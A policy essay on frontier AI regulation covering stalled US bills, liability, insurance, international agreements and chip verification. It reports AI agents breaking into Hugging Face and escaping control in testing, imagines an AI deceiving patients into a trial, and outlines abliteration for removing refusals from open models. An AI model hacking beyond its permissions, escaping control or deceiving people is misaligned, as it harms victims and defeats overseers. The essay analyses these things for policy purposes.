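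- In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

None of these has become law. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks had stalled by late September and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the November election. Lau and colleagues write that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. One, which would have made government review of frontier models mandatory, was blocked on 29 September, the day six companies signed the voluntary White House accord. Senator Mark Warner promised to keep pushing his AI safety bill after a Republican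 objection, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). A single senator can usually stop a bill from being fast-tracked, so these defeats don't show how a full vote would go.

### The case against stricter laws

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Anthropic is a leading developer, already has embedded evaluators, and would gain if similar requirements slowed its competitors. It also drafted a bill that would govern its own conduct.

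A company's support for a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad, though the suspicion is reasonable. In the two-firm race, both companies gained from a rule that made them both be careful. So far, the evidence that the industry has weakened laws is better than the evidence that it has used them to shut out competitors. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (Andrews) reports that New York reduced its requirements after pressure from technology companies. The objection therefore applies at least as much to the leaked bill's limits on government power as to Amodei's stricter public plan. Lawmakers can reduce the danger by having people outside the industry write the tests and publishing the reasons for each decision.

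Another objection is that compliance costs hurt small companies most. A cost of $10 million a year would be 2% of revenue for a company that earned $500 million, but only about 0.015% for Anthropic. The state laws largely avoid this problem by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from the main duties. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, but the main fines don't apply to it. This protects start-ups but leaves a gap, because a small company could build a very dangerous model. California's lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that they might need further legislation for such companies.

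Developers also object to following different rules in different states. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork" and note that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three laws share a basic template. A developer could write one framework for all of them and report every incident within 72 hours. All three also provide for accepting an equivalent federal incident-reporting system. The objection will become stronger if more states pass laws with conflicting definitions or tests.

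A single federal law would be simpler but could be weaker. If Congress overrode the Illinois law without requiring audits, developers would no longer have to undergo them, since no other state requires them. The Illinois law accepts a federal substitute only if it includes equivalent audits, but Congress could override that condition too.

The last major objection is that strict laws would help China catch up. The existing state laws mostly require documents, which take staff time but shouldn't delay a model by months. But Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days could use up a third to half of the roughly six-month lead in cyber capabilities that closed models have over the best open-weight models, which are Chinese. Developers might have to wait again for each much stronger model.

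Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he would combine slower development with export controls on chips and safety talks with China. The wait would apply to using a model to build its successor, so a developer might still be able to sell the model in the meantime. Whether the delay is worth the lost lead depends on how well export controls work and how much safer the extra two or three months would make the next model.

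## Could liability and insurance make developers bear the cost of harm?

State fines for breaking an AI safety law are capped at a few million dollars, but a victim who wins in court can recover the whole loss. In principle, this makes a developer treat harm to outsiders as its own cost, even if lawmakers never agree on how safe a model should be. Insurance could turn the remote threat of a huge judgment into an annual premium that falls when the company takes more care. Liability and insurance both depend on victims being able to prove their cases and on someone having enough money to pay them.

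### Negligence and strict liability

Suppose a developer is about to test an AI agent that might get onto the internet and shut down a hospital's computers, which would cost the hospital $50 million. Without live monitoring, the chance of this is 10%. Monitoring would cost $2 million and cut the chance to 4%, preventing $3 million of expected harm.

Under a negligence rule, the hospital has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand turned this test into a formula in 1947, under which skipping a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Monitoring costs $2 million and prevents $3 million of expected harm, so a developer that skipped it would owe the hospital $50 million, while one that monitored the test would owe nothing even if the agent got out. Under strict liability, the developer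 would owe the $50 million whether or not it had monitored the test.

| Developer's expected cost | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with a clear standard of care | $5 million | $2 million |
| Strict liability | $5 million | $4 million |
| Negligence, if courts find fault only 30% of the time | $1.5 million | $2 million |

The developer pays for monitoring under either of the first two rules, but the rules differ in who bears the remaining risk, which affects whether the test happens. Monitoring costs $2 million and leaves $2 million in expected harm to the hospital. If the test is worth $3 million, a developer facing a negligence rule will run it, because it pays only for monitoring and expects to gain $1 million. Under strict liability it would also pay for the harm, so it would expect to lose $1 million and would cancel. Cancelling is better for society,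 since the test's combined cost of $4 million exceeds its $3 million benefit.

The last row shows how liability gives developers less incentive to reduce risk when there is no safety standard. If judges and juries have no settled idea of what a careful developer does, they may excuse one that did nothing. In this example, monitoring is worth buying only if the chance that a court would find the developer negligent for lacking it is above 40%.

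Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide what counts as careful, but American courts apply it narrowly, to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting and to defective products. When the alleged defect is in a product's design, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which they can't answer without some idea of what good design looks like.

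### Standards as evidence and as a shield

A developer can't escape a negligence claim just by doing what everyone else does. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo, so the court held the owner responsible. The same reasoning could apply to AI testing. After agents attacked real targets during one of AISI's tests, AISI said its choice of settings had been common practice. A developer that now ran a similar test without live monitoring would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

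Kierans and colleagues, one of whom works at Hugging Face, argue that voluntary standards such as NIST's framework already carry legal force, because a court can use them to judge what was reasonable. They are partly right, since a company that never assessed its risks would have trouble defending that when the framework calls for assessment. But NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, so the framework gives a court little help in deciding whether a company's risk threshold was too high.

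A standard can also protect a defendant. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as one from NIST. A similar law for frontier AI would give developers a strong reason to adopt a standard, which is useful if the standard is demanding. If the standard only required a documented process, a developer could gain legal protection by completing paperwork and still take large risks.

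A victim's lawyers would point out that a company violated its own safety framework, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. American courts are often reluctant to treat a firm's internal rules as the legal standard, partly because doing so would punish firms for adopting strict rules.

### What victims would have to prove

In an ordinary civil case, the victim must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. This standard works badly when a model makes an existing danger somewhat worse. Suppose a group trying to make a biological weapon would succeed 10% of the time without a model's help and 15% with it. The model then made the difference in only a third of the successful attacks. No victim could show that the model probably caused their attack, so the developer would pay nothing, although its model accounted for a third of the expected harm. Courts could instead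 make the developer pay a third of each victim's losses, but they rarely divide liability by probability.

Weak evidence undermines strict liability too. If the hospital could trace the attack to the developer only half the time, monitoring would save a strictly liable developer $1.5 million but cost $2 million. Under a negligence rule with a clear standard, monitoring would save the developer $2.5 million, so it would still be worth buying.

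When a criminal misuses a model, a careless developer may not be liable for the victim's loss, because courts can treat the criminal's free choice as the legal cause. They are more willing to hold the developer liable if the crime was foreseeable. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate, and think AI companies should keep a similar responsibility. The comparison is stronger for a stolen model than for a general-purpose product with millions of lawful users, since a developer that had to pay for every misuse might withdraw features that do far more good than harm.

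A California law in force since January 2026, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), prevents a company that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law removes a defence without creating liability, so a victim still has to prove everything else. That may include intent, which is difficult to prove if no person chose to do the harmful act. The lawyer Joseph Hall, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, asks what could substitute for intent if an AI agent committed a financial crime without human instruction.

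Victims can recover large sums when these obstacles are absent. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a class action by authors over pirated copies of their work. The authors could identify their books, and copyright law sets damages per work, so they didn't have to prove what each copy had cost them. Few victims of a rogue agent or a biological attack could prove their claims so easily. Even if they did, the developer might be unable to pay (the judgment-proof problem).

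### The Hugging Face lawsuits

The break-in at Hugging Face has led to at least two lawsuits, neither of them a class action for victims. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the case appears to be the first public attempt to hold a developer liable for harm by its own rogue systems. Hugging Face is not a party, and LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access rather than damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

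LASST must show two things before the court can decide whether OpenAI was careless. The first is that LASST itself suffered a loss. It says it diverted staff and money to respond to the hack, and California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The second is that OpenAI broke the state's anti-hacking law "knowingly". LASST argues that people at OpenAI either knew what was happening or were wilfully blind to it, because they had turned off safeguards and set the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

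California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on 16 November. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that other major developers share (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). Neither case had a reported ruling as of mid-November.

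According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If the court counted each incident as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts sometimes count differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of medical implants, counting each of more than 240,000 misleading communications as a violation. The claim that OpenAI misled the public could therefore cost it more than the hacking did.

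Courts may be as useful for obtaining evidence as for making developers pay. The suit has already put the figure of 80 incidents on the public record. Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in September and, according to the complaint, received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. If the case proceeds, a judge can order the company to hand over more.

OpenAI faces other cases about harm to people who use ChatGPT. Florida's suit, filed on 1 June, combines claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The suit also names Sam Altman personally. A judgment against an executive could change behaviour more than one against the company, because the person who decided to save money by skipping a precaution would share the loss.

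### Damages for near misses

Ordinary damages can't deter a disaster so large that nobody could pay for it or so destructive that no court would be left to hear the case. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. One of Weil's examples is an AI that runs a clinical trial, can't find enough volunteers, and deceives or coerces people into taking part. The patients could sue for their injuries, but the case would also show that the developer had deployed a system that would deceive people to reach its goal.

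The size of the award depends on how much of the risk the developer would otherwise ignore. In the earlier example of a 0.1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster, society's expected loss was $5 billion. The developer was worth $400 billion, so its own expected loss was only $0.4 billion, and no court could collect the other $4.6 billion of expected harm. If the same model has a 10% chance of a near miss, punitive damages of $46 billion after a near miss would make the developer's expected cost equal to society's.

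This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If the chance of a near miss were 1%, the award would have to be $460 billion, more than the developer is worth. The near miss must also have the same causes as the catastrophe. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the punitive damages by fixing small faults unrelated to the large risk. Weil would therefore concentrate the damages on harms whose prevention would do most to reduce the chance of a disaster. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models, so that they could pay the damages.

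One serious objection is that a jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and careful experts might disagree about it by a factor of a hundred. If their estimates ran from 0.01% to 1%, the award in the example could be anywhere from $4.6 billion to $460 billion, and the higher figure is more than the company is worth. Another objection is that courts or legislatures would have to change current law, which generally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness.

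The US Constitution may be a bigger obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be lawful. If the near miss did $50 million of damage, a punitive award of nine times that would be $450 million, about 1% of what Weil's reasoning requires. In 1993 the Court had, however, upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, and almost everyone at risk from a catastrophe would be outside the case.

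Finally, the prospect of a $46 billion award would give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, many of which they don't have to report under California's SB 53. Weil's proposal would therefore work best alongside broader reporting rules, protection for whistleblowers and heavy penalties for concealment. Even if courts never adopt it, regulators could apply the same reasoning by basing fines on the harm a developer risked instead of the harm it caused.

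### How an insurer can set a standard

An insurer that has to pay for accidents wants fewer of them, and it can in effect set safety rules and penalize developers who break them. In the earlier example of the agent that might attack a hospital, a developer insured against strict liability would pay a fair premium of $5 million without monitoring and $2 million with it, ignoring the insurer's own costs. Monitoring costs less than the $3 million discount, so the developer would buy it. The insurer could also refuse to pay for accidents in unmonitored tests or refuse to insure the developer at all.

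The insurer must be able to see whether the developer follows the rule. If it can't, and charges everyone the same premium, the developer saves $2 million by skipping the monitoring and leaves the insurer to pay for the damage. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss, and it means that insurance without inspection can make an industry more dangerous than it would be with no insurance.

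Compulsory insurance can also reduce the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a start-up worth $2 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $20 billion accident, and a $50 million safeguard would halve that chance. Without insurance, the safeguard saves the start-up only $10 million in expected losses, because the start-up can't lose more than $2 billion. If the law made the start-up insure the full $20 billion, the safeguard would cut its fair premium from $200 million to $100 million, so the start-up would pay for the safeguard.

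Trout asks when these benefits outweigh moral hazard. The first condition is that companies would take too little care without insurance, leaving a problem for insurers to correct. Frontier AI fairly clearly meets this condition for catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, because customers and reputation put the least pressure on developers to prevent them. Insuring everyday product faults would bring less benefit.

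The second condition is that insurers have the means and the motive to reduce losses, which depends on the type of risk, the policyholder, the insurer and the structure of the market. Insurers are poorly placed to meet this condition for frontier AI because the risk changes with every model, there are few past losses to learn from, and one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Competition may also lead insurers to charge too little and ask too few questions. Critics of regulation by insurance point to cases where insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking and the hiding of information.

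Trout concludes that insurance won't make frontier AI much safer unless governments intervene. He proposes a compulsory scheme limited to catastrophic risks, with a single specialist insurer for the few leading developers. Ideally this would be a mutual, which its policyholders own, so each developer would lose money if another were careless. A single insurer could see everyone's near misses and would have no competitor to undercut it. A developer could not meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that it alone owns, because no outsider would then have money at risk. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, but this plan would not obviously favour it over existing insurers.

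Cyber insurance provides evidence both for and against relying on insurers to reduce risk. For years many insurers relied on questionnaires and competed on price. When ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, they raised premiums and began to turn away companies that didn't require a second proof of identity at login. The insurers did improve security, but only after they had learned from heavy losses which precaution mattered. For catastrophic AI risks, precautions need to be in place before such losses occur.

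### What insurers cover and exclude

Most AI insurance so far covers failures that customers would notice. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected, such as when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. These policies may make AI products more reliable, but developers already have a commercial reason to do that.

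Other insurers have moved to limit their exposure. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own. An exclusion doesn't reward care, because it removes cover however careful a company is.

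Developers have found little insurance for the largest risks. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. Even $300 million would cover 1.5% of a $20 billion accident. OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering setting aside investors' money to settle claims. That would help compensate victims, but it would not subject the developers to outside inspection.

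On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document it must publish before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also warns that such an incident could expose it to legal liability, and that delaying a model for more safety tests could hurt its competitive position, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026).

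### The nuclear bargain

The American nuclear industry faced the same shortage of insurance in the 1950s. Private insurers could offer only $60 million per plant, and companies were unwilling to build reactors if an accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy insurance and limited their total liability. The government at first promised another $500 million, which the industry later replaced with its own money.

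Operators of large nuclear reactors now need $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. For serious accidents, operators also give up the defence that they weren't at fault, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

Because nuclear plant operators pay for one another's accidents, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and compare their performance. The industry's mutual insurer for property damage requires its members to belong. A similar shared liability rule for AI might make each of six developers owe up to $10 billion for a catastrophe at any of them. If one developer had a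 1% chance of such a catastrophe each year, it would cost each of the other five an expected $100 million a year, giving them good reason to demand an inspection.

But the cap doesn't limit the harm, as Kierans and colleagues point out, so outsiders bear the rest of the risk. Japan's government estimates that the Fukushima disaster cost more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, which is several times what the American scheme could pay. In the AI version, six developers would raise $60 billion, or 1.2% of a $5 trillion loss. A cap might still be worth accepting in return for compulsory insurance and no-fault compensation, but only if a regulator could also stop reactors, or models, that were too dangerous. The nuclear industry has such a regulator, so the arrangement for frontier AI would be worse if Congress copied the cap but left out the licensing.

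### Buyers and investors

Large customers can demand safety before anything goes wrong. In the mid-1980s the US government ordered about 5,000 Ford cars with driver's airbags, when hardly any new cars had them, and Ford then offered the option to the public. The order helped to create a market, but it wasn't the only cause, because the government was also about to require automatic protection for passengers.

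The clearest sign of similar pressure in AI is certification. Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all voluntarily obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and corporate buyers' demand for reassurance is a likely reason. The certificate sets no limit on risk, so pressure from buyers has led to better documentation and perhaps better management, but there is no good evidence yet that it has made a developer delay a dangerous model.

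Federal purchasing has mostly pushed in a different direction. Nolan reports that in February, during the dispute over military use of Claude, President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. This shows that a large buyer can impose costs on a developer, but those costs improve safety only if the buyer wants more of it.

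Investors can press a developer to protect the value of their shares. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, put the break-in's cost to OpenAI in the millions of dollars, which is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions. Shareholders may also lack the votes to force a developer to act. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders hold a majority at its parent company, Alphabet. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its shareholders may find it hard to replace directors, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. That could protect a reckless board from worried investors as well as a cautious board from investors who want faster releases.

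A developer that sells shares to the public does take on a new legal duty, because under US securities law investors can sue over a false or misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The developer therefore has a strong incentive to describe its risks honestly and at length, but it can meet this duty by disclosing a danger without reducing it. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. The law gives the company no reason to add more, because people who don't own its shares can't sue over what its prospectus leaves out.

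## Can standards hold across borders?

A government has more reason than a developer to prevent accidents, because it answers for harm to all of its citizens. But it has little reason to count harm to foreigners, and it may fear that strict rules at home would let a rival country take the lead.

Suppose American developers and Chinese developers each create a 2% chance per year of a catastrophe that would cost each country $10 trillion. Either government could halve the risk from its own developers with a rule that costs its country $150 billion in slower growth and lost military advantage. If only one government acts, its country avoids $100 billion of expected harm and ends up $50 billion worse off, while the other country gains $100 billion without paying anything. If both act, each avoids $200 billion and ends up $50 billion better off. The governments are in the same position as the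 two firms in the race described earlier. If the rule cost only $80 billion, though, each government should adopt it whatever the other did.

### What companies and governments asked for in 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter about AI that automates AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatories, according to the blogger Willison (2026). They wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They did not ask for a slowdown, and signing did not commit them or their employers to anything. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)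 reported that Sam Altman had also said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can, so an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. The essay proposed three steps:

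- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the call the same day, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already dissented. According to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026), Musk endorsed it by posting "Dario is right", and Altman told staff that OpenAI was considering slowing down. Only Anthropic took on an obligation, which was to let in the evaluators, and it did not promise to slow down alone.

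In September 2026, a group of national leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The list of 21 September had the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya. Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries by the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The leaders called for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and common standards. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene governments when models crossed capability thresholds. None promised to pass a law. The United States and China did not sign, as The Hague Insider reported in *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026), so the signatories had little direct authority over the companies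 that worried them.

On 23 September Altman asked the UN Security Council for common international standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted fast systems for classifying and reporting incidents, and secure channels for sharing news of threats. The request was not binding on anyone, including OpenAI. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. If a regulator applied that test strictly, some current developers might fail it. METR, for example, found Anthropic's evidence inadequate for ruling out misalignment.

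The most detailed promises came on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The developers promised to build ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. They committed in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for incidents. They also saw value in strengthening existing reporting arrangements and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

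The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The declaration sets no shared limits on risk. Its signatories did commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, which could matter in countries with demanding standards but adds nothing in countries with no standards.

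### China's rules

China has binding rules for AI, and one of its standards has numerical pass marks, which the American state laws lack. Since August 2023, companies that offer certain generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to assess the services' security and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published guidance on the assessment, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

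Under the 2024 document, a developer tests its model on at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything.

Most of these tests concern content. The document lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of personal rights and unreliable answers. A model could pass and still help someone break into a power company. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, so they would not have covered a Chinese equivalent of the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

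China's guidance on catastrophic risk is less binding. The standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the use of AI to help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it carries no penalties. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" that models should not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. It resembles the Western company frameworks and is also voluntary.

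These documents suggest that Chinese and Western experts worry about some of the same dangers. China already has a regulator that checks models before public launch, so it could add tests for dangerous capabilities without building a new system. However, foreign governments would need to see how the regulator ran those tests before relying on the results.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer can monitor a model that runs on its own servers, block dangerous users and fix the model's safeguards after release. It can do none of this once people download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run their own copies. The Paris promise to build shutdown mechanisms doesn't cover these copies because it applies only to operations within the developer's control.

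Users can also remove the safeguards. The Paris signatories acknowledged the danger of one method, called abliteration. A user runs the model on harmful and harmless requests, compares its internal activity to find the pattern associated with refusing, and edits the weights to suppress that pattern. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that this worked on 13 open models with little loss of other abilities. It is far cheaper than training a model. A standard that tested only whether a downloadable model refused dangerous requests would be nearly useless. The test should cover what the model can do after a competent attacker has removed its safeguards.

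Open-weight models are roughly six months behind closed ones in hacking. If a closed model acquires a dangerous ability in January, strict safeguards may keep criminals from using it until about July, when a downloadable model catches up. The delay is valuable if software companies use it to fix their products, but a standard that binds only closed developers won't offer much more.

A country could forbid its own developers to release weights above some capability threshold, but foreign developers could still publish theirs. Governments could order hosting sites to take a model down, but people who already had copies could keep sharing them. Open models also have large benefits, including letting independent researchers study safety without a company's permission. Even Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, has said it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", as Willison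 notes.

### Enforcing a standard abroad

A large market can set rules for foreign companies that want to sell there. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, and covers the riskiest downloadable models as well as closed ones. If EU customers provided 15% of Anthropic's revenue, that would be about $10 billion a year at the company's third-quarter rate, so Anthropic would rather spend $500 million on compliance than leave the EU market.

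Market access gives regulators less leverage over a developer that earns little from the market. A company that gives its model away may have few European sales to lose. Other companies can withhold a product. In 2024, Meta kept a new image-capable model out of the EU because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. The model's absence may have protected Europeans from some misuse, but it wouldn't have protected them from a dangerous agent that escaped from a data centre in Texas.

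Civil aviation shows how market access can support an international standard. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country must accept another country's airworthiness certificate for an aircraft if the certificate meets the international minimum. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets that minimum. ICAO inspects how well governments supervise aviation, but it can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft.

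Countries with valuable markets can penalize countries that fall short of a standard by restricting their access. In May 2021 the FAA decided that Mexico's regulator did not meet ICAO standards and barred Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States. The restriction lasted until September 2023, after Mexico had reformed its law and its regulator. The airlines lost business because of their government's failings, so they had a reason to want stricter supervision. An AI agreement could similarly restrict new models from countries whose regulators don't test properly.

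Accepting another country's tests would also make a standard less burdensome for developers. If four countries each ran a 30-day review in turn, a developer would wait 120 days instead of 30. The international network of AI institutes has begun to agree on how to run evaluations, and the standard format promised in Paris would help countries compare results. But governments must trust the tester. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did, and European regulators later reviewed it themselves before letting it fly again. If developers could choose where to be tested, countries might also compete to attract them with easy tests.

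The comparison with aviation is weaker in other respects. An airliner has to land in a country to serve it, so officials can inspect it there, whereas people can use a foreign model over the internet. A country that bans an unsafe airline protects most of its people from that airline's crashes, but banning a model does little to protect them from a pandemic that someone abroad used it to start. The Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft, and a similar exclusion for AI would leave out some of the systems that rival governments fear most.

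### Chips and verification

Control over chips gives the United States influence even over developers that don't depend on American customers. Training frontier models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and a few companies in the United States and allied countries dominate their design and manufacture. The US has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. Anthropic credits these controls with helping democracies keep a substantial lead in computing power, but smugglers have brought banned chips into China through front companies.

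The US export controls on chips slow Chinese developers without giving them a reason to be careful, because a developer that tests its models thoroughly can't buy more restricted chips than a reckless one can. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the controls as part of a US strategy of racing ahead while holding China back. Washington could instead offer chips in return for inspections and safeguards, but that would help a rival catch up. In December 2025 President Trump offered to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. He could also have attached a safety condition.

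Chips may be more useful for verification. Large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide from satellites, and inspectors could count the chips inside. Inspectors would find it harder to tell what the chips are doing, since the same ones can train a new model or serve customers. A developer could keep records of its computations, and inspectors could rerun a random sample to see whether the results matched. They would need close access to valuable secrets, which the inspected country might reasonably fear losing.

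Inspections also have to be frequent. Suppose a secret training project takes six months and begins at a random time. A yearly inspection on a known date would miss it half the time, and a government that could pick the start date would always avoid the inspection. Monthly inspections would not leave enough time between visits to complete the project, but they could still miss one at an undeclared site. An agreement based on counting chips would also weaken as developers found ways to train the same model with fewer chips.

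Amodei told the Security Council that governments need ways to evaluate frontier models and verify commitments. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that the US use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid progress. This preparation would be worthwhile even if a government doubts an agreement will happen, because nobody could build a trusted inspection system during a crisis.

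### Would binding rules hand China the lead?

Opponents of binding rules argue that American restraint would only let a less careful or more hostile developer build advanced AI first. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who leads national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that the US was ahead, but that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power and lagged meaningfully only in computing power. Early in 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from about four to fourteen months.

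A seven-month lead leaves time for some precautions but not others. One three-month delay would leave the US four months ahead if Chinese developers kept up their pace, and a third such delay would put it behind. But Chinese developers learn from American ones, through published research and through distillation (training a model on another model's answers). If they could advance only by copying, an American delay would hold them back too, and the lead would stay at seven months. A three-month delay would probably shorten the lead, but by less than three months. Nobody has measured this effect well.

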